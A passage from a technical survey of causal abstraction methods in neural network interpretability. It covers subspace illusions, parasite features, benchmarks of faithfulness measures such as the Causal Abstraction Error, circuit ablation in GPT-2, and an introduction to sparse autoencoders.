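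The simplest rule is to allow only linear maps. A reasonable argument for this rule in language models is that later layers can easily read information stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. Smaller networks do provide examples, including recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, where a vector's direction identifies the symbol and its size gives the position. A linear map cannot hold an arbitrary lookup table, so the restriction blocks the construction in the theorem, but it does not block every wrong explanation.

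### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how a swap along a single direction can mislead. This illusion requires two directions in a layer's activations. One is correlated with the feature of interest but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on ordinary inputs, but it would affect the output if activated.

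Let *d* be the activation along the disconnected direction and *m* the activation along the dormant one. Suppose the output flips when *m* exceeds 0.5. The base input has *d* = −1, the source input has *d* = 1, and both have *m* = 0.

| Replaced in the base run | *d* afterwards | *m* afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| *m* | −1 | 0 | unchanged |
| The diagonal, (*d* + *m*)/√2 | 0 | 1 | flips |

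The diagonal component goes from −0.71 to 0.71, which raises both *d* and *m* by 1. The information comes from *d* and the effect comes from *m*, and the network itself never connects them, but the change makes it look as if the diagonal holds the feature and controls the output. Makelov and colleagues add that if this happens along one direction, it will probably happen in larger subspaces too, because a large layer is likely to contain other directions that barely vary with the feature, and adding them to the subspace changes little.

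Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the original paper and the reply. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine feature can also lie partly along a direction that has no effect. For example, suppose the feature sets both *d* and *m* to −1 on some ordinary inputs and both to 1 on others, and later layers read only *m*. The diagonal then holds the feature, even though its *d* component has no effect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* highlights another argument from the reply, that an explanation found by distributed alignment search still lets people predict and control the network.

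The geometric argument is right, so an inert component is not enough to discredit an alignment. But the two cases are easy to tell apart if we know the directions, since *m* follows the feature on ordinary inputs in one and stays at 0 in the other. The argument from prediction and control is weaker, because the diagonal in the table's example lets us predict what a swap will do but gives a false account of how the network reaches its output when nobody intervenes.

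### Parasite features

The 2026 paper describes a broader problem, the parasite feature. It arises when an alignment map connects a direction that separates inputs by some property with a second direction that steers the output, even though the network does not use the first to set the second. Neither direction has to be inert or dormant.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd grammar rule, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman are". Suppose the layer holds two values, *g* and *n*, where *g* is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the verb is plural when *n* is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so *n* is always −1. The layer can also be described by *u* = *g* and *v* = *n* − *g*, which is an invertible linear map.

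| | *u* | *v* | *g* | *n* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | singular |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | singular |
| Base with *u* from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | plural |

The swap gives the output that the absurd rule predicts, but the network has not used gender to choose the verb. Changing *g* while keeping *v* fixed forces *n* to change, so the map creates the link between gender and the verb. A swap between two feminine subjects would reveal the mistake, because it changes nothing and the verb stays singular. This check works only because the network breaks the rule on ordinary sentences, so it can't detect a wrong algorithm that gets the ordinary outputs right.

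The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which this always works. In the example, we could use *v* = *n* − *kg* for any number *k*, and a swap would then change *n* by *k* times the difference in *g*. For a perfect score, *k* has to satisfy

(*M* + θ)/2δ < *k* < *e*/*s*

Here 2δ is the smallest gap between the two kinds of input along the separating direction, and *s* is the largest spread within either kind. The output is settled once the steering value is more than θ from zero. *M* is the largest distance from zero among ordinary states, and *e* is the smallest distance from an ordinary state to the threshold. The left-hand condition ensures that a swap between kinds switches every state to the other output, and the right-hand condition ensures that a swap within a kind leaves the output unchanged. A suitable *k* exists if the two kinds form tight clusters that are far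 enough apart. Rotations cannot amplify a difference in this way, but the paper proves a similar result for them under stricter conditions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, this was enough to make gender control whether the verb was singular or plural in test sentences. Rotations alone had some effect but were much less consistent.

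The second experiment matters more because nobody would seriously propose that rule. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99 percent accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored value for 27 + 64, which needs a carry, with the value for 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In an earlier benchmark, this variable was considered plausible but could not be located with rotations. The swaps worked with the slightly more flexible map, which might look like the discovery of a variable that rotations had missed.

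Further tests point to a parasite. The researchers moved the activations to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed by ten along the other. The researchers ran the same test on a feature that the Pythia model really uses, whether the subject is singular or plural. There, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Removing the plane from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the plane to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Most tellingly, the researchers could also train a map that made the carry signal change the answer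 by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

Parasites are a problem for all four replies. The map is linear, works on new test inputs, and needs only four more numbers than a rotation. A comparison with a random network might not help either, since training may have created both directions the parasite uses. The extra tests help, but they require judgement. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite as a link between causally independent directions, and they acknowledge that they use "causally independent" informally. Grammar is enough to decide whether gender and verb number are independent. Deciding this for the carry took several kinds of evidence, and even perpendicular diagonals are only a sign that two directions are unrelated.

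### Activations that no input produces

Many of these false alignments depend on putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself. In the proof of the 2025 theorem, the map is built to send every mixed state to activations that no ordinary run produces. In the subspace illusion, *m* becomes 1 although it is 0 on every input. A natural requirement would be that swapped activations resemble ordinary ones.

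*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* separates two kinds of departure. In Sutter, Yao and colleagues' summary, a harmless one stays within directions that do not affect the output, while a pernicious one activates something that is inactive in normal use. Rejecting both kinds would be too strict. Suppose a layer stores *left* and also a record of the first two objects, and later layers ignore the record. If the base has two equal objects and we change *left* to "unequal", the new value contradicts the record. No input could produce that combination, but the swap is still a good test of *left*.

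The requirement would also be too lenient, because a swap can move the network to a state that it often reaches from other inputs. In the example of "the man" and "the woman", the swap leaves the network with *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, which is the state that "the women" would produce. Sutter, Yao and colleagues make the same point about parasites in general. Measuring how far a swap moves the network from its ordinary activations can identify dormant directions, but a normal-looking state does not show that the network would have reached it in the way the explanation claims.

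### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Several explanations may also pass at once, even if none of the alignments is spurious. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With so few neurons, the researchers could search exhaustively for explanations.

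They first looked for circuits by deleting part of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Then they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, requiring the interpretation to commute with the network's computation from layer to layer. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Working in the other direction, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might store their intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

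A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron's value is *a* + *b*, where each input is 0 or 1. It computes "*a* or *b*" if we count any value above 0.5 as true, and "*a* and *b*" if we count only values above 1.5 as true.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The table gives medians over networks trained on a single logic gate.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Interpretations of circuits | Placements of algorithms |
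|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

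Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanations disagree about. The paper compares this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A closer comparison is coarse-graining the chain with four states in a row, where one grouping follows the slow crossing between the chain's halves and another is exactly lumpable. Physicists can use both, because each describes a different coarse variable of the same system. Similarly, reading a neuron as "or" at one threshold doesn't conflict with reading it as "and" at another. Both readings are true, and the only mistake would be to call one the neuron's real function. Many of the 45,543 interpretations may be compatible in this way, in which case the total overstates the problem.

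Other pairs of explanations do conflict. If one circuit includes a neuron and another treats it as irrelevant, they imply different results when someone changes that neuron in the full network. Both can still have passed, because each circuit is tested with everything else deleted. The paper suggests requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out, which means testing the unmapped variables too. Two algorithms can also agree on every tested input and differ on others. There is little room for this with XOR, which has only four inputs apart from the noise added in training. With a language model, the choice between two such algorithms matters because they may predict different behavior on unfamiliar prompts.

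Work from 2026 tends to treat alignments as non-unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses definitions that allow many alignment maps between the same network and coarse model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve a constructive abstraction once the groups of variables are fixed. With an answer, researchers could count alignments that differ only by such a change as one explanation. They still could not use it to determine whether that explanation is a parasite, because the analysis assumes that the abstraction it starts from is correct.

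## Do the scores tell right from wrong when the answer is known?

Nobody knows for certain how a trained language model adds two numbers, so when an account of it scores well, the account may be right or the score may be too lenient. Méloux and colleagues therefore tested the scores on ten simulated systems that people already understand. They paired each system with an accepted coarse description and wrote the coarse-graining map by hand. Then they spoiled each pairing in several ways and checked which scores got worse.

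| Fine model | Coarse description | One deliberate fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gas of 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Wrong exponent on temperature |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka-Volterra population equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Brownian particles on a line | Heat equation in one dimension | No diffusion |
| Vibrating lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | Diffusion ten times too strong |
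| Magnetic atoms on a lattice | Ising model | Coupling between neighbours doubled |
| Transformer compiled from a ranking program | The program | Ranks reversed |
| Genes in a fly embryo | A gene in one cell switches on another in the next cells | Map points to the wrong cells |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Arithmetic on whole numbers | Internal carry inverted |
| Voltages in a small adding circuit | Logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
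| Transistors of the 6502 processor | Gates, or the instruction set | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

The gas particles exert Lennard-Jones forces, attracting one another at moderate distances and repelling up close. In the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, each atom's spin tends to line up with its neighbours. The compiler Tracr wrote the transformer's weights directly from a program, so the transformer's computation is known. Jonas and Kording studied the 6502 chip without recovering its textbook description. Here that description is given, and the task is only to recognise that it is right.

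### Why most measures failed

Méloux and colleagues rescaled all thirty-odd measures so that 0 means no error and 1 means the largest possible error. After looking at the scores, they decided that a right description should score at most 0.10 and a wrong one at least 0.15.

The simplest measures compare only outputs, so they can miss errors in intermediate steps. For example, one faulty coarse model of the two-bit adder inverts the carry from the first digit to the second, then inverts it back when it computes the sum, so every sum is still correct. But if someone adds 0 and 0 and forces the carry to 1, the wires give 2, while the faulty model, in which 1 means "no carry", gives 0.

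Measures of how the output responds to changes in the input have the same limitation, because they never intervene on the carry. Measures based on statistics or representations, including probes, can detect the carry but don't test what it does. Some of these measures, those based on the information bottleneck, also assigned large errors to correct descriptions. The information bottleneck weighs how much a description compresses against how much it predicts.

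The causal abstraction measures were best at distinguishing right descriptions from wrong ones, and they applied to the most systems. The benchmark's design partly explains this result, because many of the faults leave ordinary outputs unchanged, so comparing outputs could not have found them. The paper also acknowledges that one family of measures, the Sobol indices, ran on too few samples to be tested fairly. The benchmark is stronger evidence about differences among the causal measures, since its design did not guarantee that they would succeed.

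### The Causal Abstraction Error

The measure that did best is one that Méloux and colleagues introduced themselves, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). For a fine model *L*, a coarse model *H* and a map τ, it is

CAE = average of *D*[ *H*(*i\**), τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)) ]

over outside conditions *u* and matching interventions *i* and *i\**, where *D* is a distance such as the squared difference. This is the gap between the two routes around the commuting square. Beckers and colleagues measured the same gap but took the worst intervention, which is harder to estimate from a sample than an average.

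There are two ways to sample interventions. Top-down sampling randomly chooses how many coarse variables to set, which ones, and to what values, then picks a fine state that matches. In the circuit of voltages, "set this input to 1" might become 4.8 volts, since anything from 4.5 to 5.5 counts as 1. Bottom-up sampling chooses the fine values first and translates them into coarse ones.

Both versions of the score are zero for exact descriptions, but they can differ for others. When the researchers added noise to the gene network, bottom-up sampling often produced values near a boundary between two coarse states. The noise then pushed results across the boundary, so even the right description appeared to make errors. Top-down sampling produced values away from the boundaries. It also gave the higher error when the coarse rule for the genes was backwards, because it set the coarse states that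 exposed the mistake.

The second ingredient is a test of the unmapped variables, which the procedure overwrites on some trials with noise, or with random values if they are Boolean. The coarse model has no counterpart to this change, so its prediction stays the same. If the fine model's translated output changes, the variables were relevant, and the error rises.

When one description rests on another, as with the processor's transistors, gates and instructions, the error of the whole chain is at most the sum of the errors of its steps if *D* is the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A coarse-graining map cannot increase it, so the amplification that Beckers and colleagues found with other distances does not occur. The proof assumes that the interventions sampled at each level match those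 sampled at the next.

### Six faults that ordinary runs hide

For a harder test, Méloux and colleagues built six small models with faults that are invisible on ordinary runs or appear only under particular interventions. The full CAE detected the faults in all six. The table shows the results for IIA and for the CAE without its test of unmapped variables.

| Fine model | Wrong description | IIA | CAE, unmapped variables untested |
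|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped food supply changes the final number of prey | Starting populations determine the outcome | missed | missed |
| *y* = *m* OR (*a* XOR *b*) | *y* = *m* | missed | missed |
| *m* = 2*x*, *z* = *m* + 3 | *m* = 3*x*, *z* = ⅔*m* + 3 | missed | caught |
| *m* = 2*x* + 1, *y* = 3*x* + 2 | *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5 | caught | caught |
| *y* = 1 if *m* ≥ 2, and *m* is only ever 0 or 2 | *y* = 1 if *m* ≥ 1 | caught | caught |
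| *m* = 2*x* + 1, *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5 | *y* = 3*x* + 2 | missed | caught |

The second row is the hidden XOR leak. In the description, *m* copies the input *x*, and the output *y* copies *m*. Two other variables, *a* and *b*, are unmapped, so the description implies that they do nothing. Both are 0 on ordinary runs, so *a* XOR *b* is 0 and *y* equals *m*, as described.

Setting *m* directly doesn't expose the leak. If *x* is 0 and someone sets *m* to 1, both models output 1. Copying *a* and *b* from another ordinary run would not help either, because they are 0 there too. An experimenter has to give them new values:

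| *m* | *a* | *b* | True output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | any | any | 1 | 1 |

Switching both variables on together still misses the leak, as does any test that sets *m* to 1, because the OR hides it. If all three values are chosen at random, a quarter of the trials reveal the leak on average, so ten trials would all miss it about 6 percent of the time.

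The third row shows a different weakness of IIA. If *x* is 1 in the base run and 2 in the source run, a swap sets *m* to 4 in the fine model, which gives *z* = 7. In the wrong description, the swap sets *m* to 6, which also gives *z* = 7. Under IIA, each model uses its own value of *m*, so the description's two errors cancel. The CAE instead sets *m* to the same value in both models. At *m* = 6, the fine model gives *z* = 9 and the description gives *z* = 7.

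The last two results for IIA are puzzling. In the fifth model, a swap between ordinary runs can only set *m* to 0 or 2. The right and wrong thresholds agree at both values, so IIA should have missed the fault. In the sixth model, swapping *m* changes the true output but not the predicted one, so IIA should have caught the fault. The benchmark's version of IIA therefore seems to differ from the one researchers use on networks. The first three misses are more informative because they follow from the definition.

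Testing unmapped variables also has a drawback. In the fifth model, the added noise sometimes pushed the fine model into states that ordinary runs never reach. This raised the error of the right description and made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one.

### How many interventions does it take?

Méloux and colleagues computed each score 100 times for the right description and 100 times for the wrong one, then ran a statistical test on the difference. For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions per score were enough to separate the two almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulated pressure fluctuates. Someone studying a trained network has no description known to be right to compare against.

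Thirty is also far too few if the fault is rare. To measure this, the researchers compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence by size, with lengths from 2 to 15. The wrong description erred only when the first token was the smallest, ranking it highest instead of lowest. The first token is the smallest in 1/ℓ of sequences of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to ℓ, or as 1/*p* for a fault that affects a fraction *p* of inputs.

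The reason is simple. The chance that *n* random trials all miss the fault is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

If *p* is 0.001, a 95 percent chance of finding the fault requires 2,995 interventions. Thirty would find it only 3 percent of the time, and 1,000 would find it 63 percent of the time. The paper's estimate for the ranking task is about 2.5/*p*, which here gives 2,500 interventions and a 92 percent chance of finding the fault.

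This calculation assumes that a right description never fails, so one failure is enough to reject it. But descriptions of language models usually fail on some swaps anyway. Suppose 15 percent of swaps fail for other reasons, and a fault makes every swap fail on 0.1 percent of inputs. The overall failure rate rises from 15 percent to 15.085 percent. Even if researchers knew the 15 percent figure exactly, they would need about 1.9 million swaps to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of swaps needed now grows as 1/*p*² instead of 1/*p*. Finding the fault from the average failure rate is therefore impractical, and the alternative is to guess which inputs might be affected and test those separately.

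### A description that is only sometimes right

The gas can be used to check whether the size of the CAE is meaningful. The ideal gas law treats particles as points that don't interact, and the van der Waals equation corrects for their size and attraction. At low density, both had small errors in predicting any one of pressure, volume and temperature from the other two.

| Predicted quantity | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
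|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

The paper calls the van der Waals equation marginally more faithful in most conditions, but in these figures it is better only for pressure. Each score comes from ten samples, so the differences may be noise.

Larger departures gave clearer results. As Méloux and colleagues increased the density, the error of the ideal gas law climbed steadily, while that of the van der Waals equation stayed below 0.05 over a much wider range. Above about half of the highest density tested, both errors were close to 1. Both laws also failed at low temperatures, where the particles clump together. The researchers also changed the law so that pressure depended on a power of temperature. The error was near zero for the correct power, 1, and rose to about 0.7 for a power of 0.5. The CAE can show where a description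 stops working, at least when someone varies the right condition.

### Training on the wrong interventions

Earlier work had used causal abstraction to build coarse models as well as to judge them. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), Dyer, Bishop and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive substitute for an epidemic simulation. In the simulation, each person occupies a cell of a grid and is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with *k* infected neighbours catches the disease with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>. A lockdown sets α to zero for a few steps. The coarse state is the number of people in each condition.

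The researchers trained three kinds of substitute model, or surrogate: the standard equations for an epidemic, a neural network, and a combination of the two. They trained one copy of each on runs without lockdowns and another on a mixture of runs with and without them. On new runs from the mixture, the best surrogate's squared error was 5.5 times as large when it had been trained only on runs without lockdowns. On runs without lockdowns, the copy trained only on those runs was somewhat more accurate, so ordinary validation would have led to choosing the wrong copy.

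The mistakes could have changed a decision. In one example, the surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. In the simulation, any lockdown was better than none. But one of the five neural networks trained without lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" as the best policy, and none of the five ranked it worst. No surrogate trained on the mixture ranked it best.

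The 2023 version of the work, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, adds that both training sets contained interventions, since the researchers set the infection rate and the initial number of cases in every run. A surrogate can therefore be accurate for one family of interventions and badly wrong for another. The same could be true of a network description tested only with swaps at one location.

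Dyer and colleagues also prove a bound on how often a surrogate gets an individual intervention badly wrong. The probability of an error of at least ε, measured as relative entropy, is at most the average cross-entropy divided by ε. Cross-entropy includes the simulation's own randomness, so it can be large even for a perfect surrogate. For the best surrogate it was about 1,990, so the bound doesn't limit how often errors smaller than that occur, and predictions become useless well before errors get that large. The evidence that this surrogate works comes from the test runs. The surrogates' practical benefit was modest, since they ran about three times faster than the simulation.

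### Learning the coarse variable

Dyer and colleagues knew which coarse variables they wanted, whereas Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, choose only an outcome *Y* and learn its coarse cause *Z*, a weighted sum of the fine variables. The interventions are shifts, which add an amount to a variable while leaving its usual causes in effect. A second set of weights converts the fine shifts into a shift of *Z*. Training adjusts both sets of weights so that the coarse model predicts how the shifts affect *Y*.

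Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> drives *X*<sub>2</sub>, which drives *X*<sub>3</sub>, which drives *Y*, each with strength 1. The coarse cause is *X*<sub>3</sub> alone, with weights (0, 0, 1), because *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> affect *Y* only through *X*<sub>3</sub>. The weights for interventions are (1, 1, 1), because shifting any of the three variables by the same amount has the same effect on *Y*. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Kekić and colleagues prove that this solution is unique up to scale, provided the outcome does not feed back into its causes and the interventions cover all the candidate variables.

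The procedure recovered the known solution in random linear models. The researchers then applied it to four unequal masses joined by springs, with the speed of their centre of mass in a diagonal direction as the outcome. It found two causes, the horizontal and vertical motion of the whole system, and weighted each mass in proportion to how heavy it was, as Newtonian mechanics requires. In a third experiment, a ball rolled between two valleys and settled in one of them. The procedure put most weight on the ball's motion just before it reached the hump between the valleys, when a push could still change the outcome, even though the ball's position near the end predicts the result best.

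Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, allowed curved relationships and studied trained systems. They added small random changes to a controller's actions and learned which states and actions affected its total reward. One controller, trained to swing a pendulum upright, did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another let the pendulum tip over at the top. For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, the method indicated that balls near the outer edge of the table or bouncing close to the net were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

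These findings concern the behaviour of trained controllers. The researchers changed the actions but not the activations of the networks that chose them, so the results show little about how those networks work. The theorem that guarantees a unique answer assumes shifts in both the states and the actions, but the experiments did not shift the states.

### From adders to language models

Failures on the benchmark are more likely to generalize to language models than successes. If a measure cannot detect an inverted carry in a two-bit adder, there is no reason to trust it to detect one in a network with billions of weights. Even a measure that succeeds on the adder may fail on the larger network, because the benchmark leaves out most of what makes networks hard to analyze.

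Its only neural network, the compiled transformer, ranks three tokens in the main test. The map covers the transformer's input tokens and output ranks but none of the layers between them, so intervening amounts to choosing inputs and reading the answers. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the effort needed to find a rare fault does not depend on a model's depth or width. The arithmetic above shows that this is true for faults in the outputs, but the experiment provides no evidence that it holds for faults in the account of the inner layers.

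The maps are also much simpler than those for a trained network. In four of the ten systems, including the gas and the processor, the simulator already outputs the coarse variables and the map just copies them. The CAE takes the map as given and cannot fully rule out a contrived one. According to the paper that proposes it, using separate groups of variables, testing the unmapped ones and intervening on several variables at once make it harder for a contrived map to score well. None of these measures would show that a map found by searching through a large network reflects how the network works.

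According to the paper, all the coarse models in the benchmark are deterministic, whereas accounts of language models often have to predict probabilities. The benchmark's systems are also idealised, and most of the descriptions are either right or clearly broken. The best account of how Alpaca compares prices had an IIA of 0.86. If this is treated as an error of 0.14, it falls between the benchmark's limits for right and wrong.

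The test of unmapped variables is the hardest part to transfer, although it is the CAE's main advantage over its rivals. According to the paper, at most two of the ten systems have any unmapped variables, yet it describes one of those two, the two-bit adder, as having none. Most of the evidence for the test comes from the food supply and the XOR leak. In several circuits, the researchers also exempt the internal wires from the test, because the coarse description summarises what those wires do and overwriting them would break the circuit.

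Most of a language model's activations resemble those wires. In Alpaca, the variables of the price algorithm took up only a small share of the coordinates at one location, and the rest presumably carry the wording of the question and other information the model needs to answer. Replacing them with noise would probably ruin the answer even if the algorithm were right, while leaving them all unchanged would let a hidden backup path go unnoticed. Before running the test, a researcher would have to decide which activations are supposed to be irrelevant and which ones the model needs but the description omits, even though the test was partly meant to find this out.

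## How do circuits and feature dictionaries fare when tested?

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that its components produce a behaviour and that the rest of the network is irrelevant to it. The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how this model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others make later heads attend less to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

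### Removing everything outside the circuit

Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network, which means overwriting its activations with values that carry no information about the task. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that have the same wording but three unrelated names. The average preserves the grammar these sentences share and removes the names. The researchers left all the MLPs, the processing steps between attention layers, in place. The model cannot do the task without them, so the circuit relies on a large part of the network that it does not explain.

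A network gives each token a score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" over "John". This difference averages 3.56 in the full model (odds of about 35 to 1) and 3.10 in the circuit (about 22 to 1), so the circuit recovers 87 percent of it. Circuit researchers call this measure faithfulness, although it compares only outputs.

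Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer and needs only one. A circuit with one route gets a perfect score, but removing that route disables the circuit and leaves the network working. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness. With *F* for the average logit difference, *N* for the network and *C* for the circuit,

*F*(*N* without *K*) ≈ *F*(*C* without *K*) for every set *K* of components in the circuit

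This is a commuting square in which the intervention on both models is removing *K*, although it compares averages over sentences rather than individual outputs. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers built up *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed several kinds of heads, and nobody has explained them.

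Redundancy is one reason completeness is hard to achieve. Removing all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Random removals showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so choosing between the two by their outputs alone would have favoured the worse description.

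The third criterion, minimality, requires every component to make a difference, at least after some others are removed. All the components passed, though a few changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

The verbal account also led to a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. With an added sentence about Mary, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. An added sentence about John did not increase errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

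### What replaces the removed parts?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the same circuit gets very different scores depending on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues had removed whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed the individual connections outside the circuit, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100 percent. Replacing activations with values from one other sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

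A circuit's score, meaning its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, even depends on whether you average before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 in the full model and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100 percent. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. In the real data, scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel.

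The choice of ablation can change which connections belong to a circuit, so it is more than a measurement problem. For example, a compiled transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another input changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information and breaks the computation, so the connection is included. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In causal abstraction terms, choosing an ablation means choosing which interventions on the unmapped variables count.

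Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fix these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. They define faithfulness as

*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

where *m* is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A method ranks the connections by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking. One of its scores is the area between *f* and 1 as the share of connections grows from 0 to 1, so zero is best. For the task with two names, the best methods scored 0.01 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.74 for random rankings. For difficult school science questions, the best score was 0.18.

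The area is a poor measure of how well small circuits do, because those with fewer than a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of it. If *f* were 0 for circuits with up to 2 percent of the connections and 1 for those with at least 5 percent, the score would still be an excellent 0.035. Small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand, and they often do badly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness between −0.25 and 0.20 for one method's circuits with 5 percent of GPT-2's connections. Faithfulness was in this range whether the test sentences introduced the two names in the same order as the sentences used to find the circuit or in the opposite order.

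A circuit that matches the model's outputs can also still have the wrong connections. Mueller and colleagues trained one model to contain a known circuit. On this model, the method with the best overall results ranked a connection from the circuit above one outside it only 71 percent of the time, and the best method for this model did so 81 percent of the time.

A circuit specifies enough for a limited causal abstraction test, which checks whether the parts it leaves out matter. Its variables are the components it keeps, its map copies their values and drops the rest, and its equations are the network's own. Testing the account of repeated names also requires variables for the repetition, equations that use them, and a map from activations to their values. Mueller and colleagues supply these for GPT-2, with one variable for which name is repeated and another for its position. The best alignment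 of either variable predicted the logit difference after a swap with a mean squared error of at least 2.08. The typical error is therefore about 1.4, which is large for a quantity that averages 3.56 in the original study, so the account of the heads is better qualitatively than quantitatively.

### Feature dictionaries and what they leave over

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features that combine neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of such features. It rewrites an activation vector **x** as

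**x** = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> **d**<sub>*i*</sub> + **e**

where **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is its strength and **e** is an unexplained remainder. (A constant vector is usually added too.) Training makes **e** small while penalising the number or strength of active features, so only a few of the thousands or millions of features are active on any token. The two aims conflict, because a sparser description is easier to read but leaves more over.

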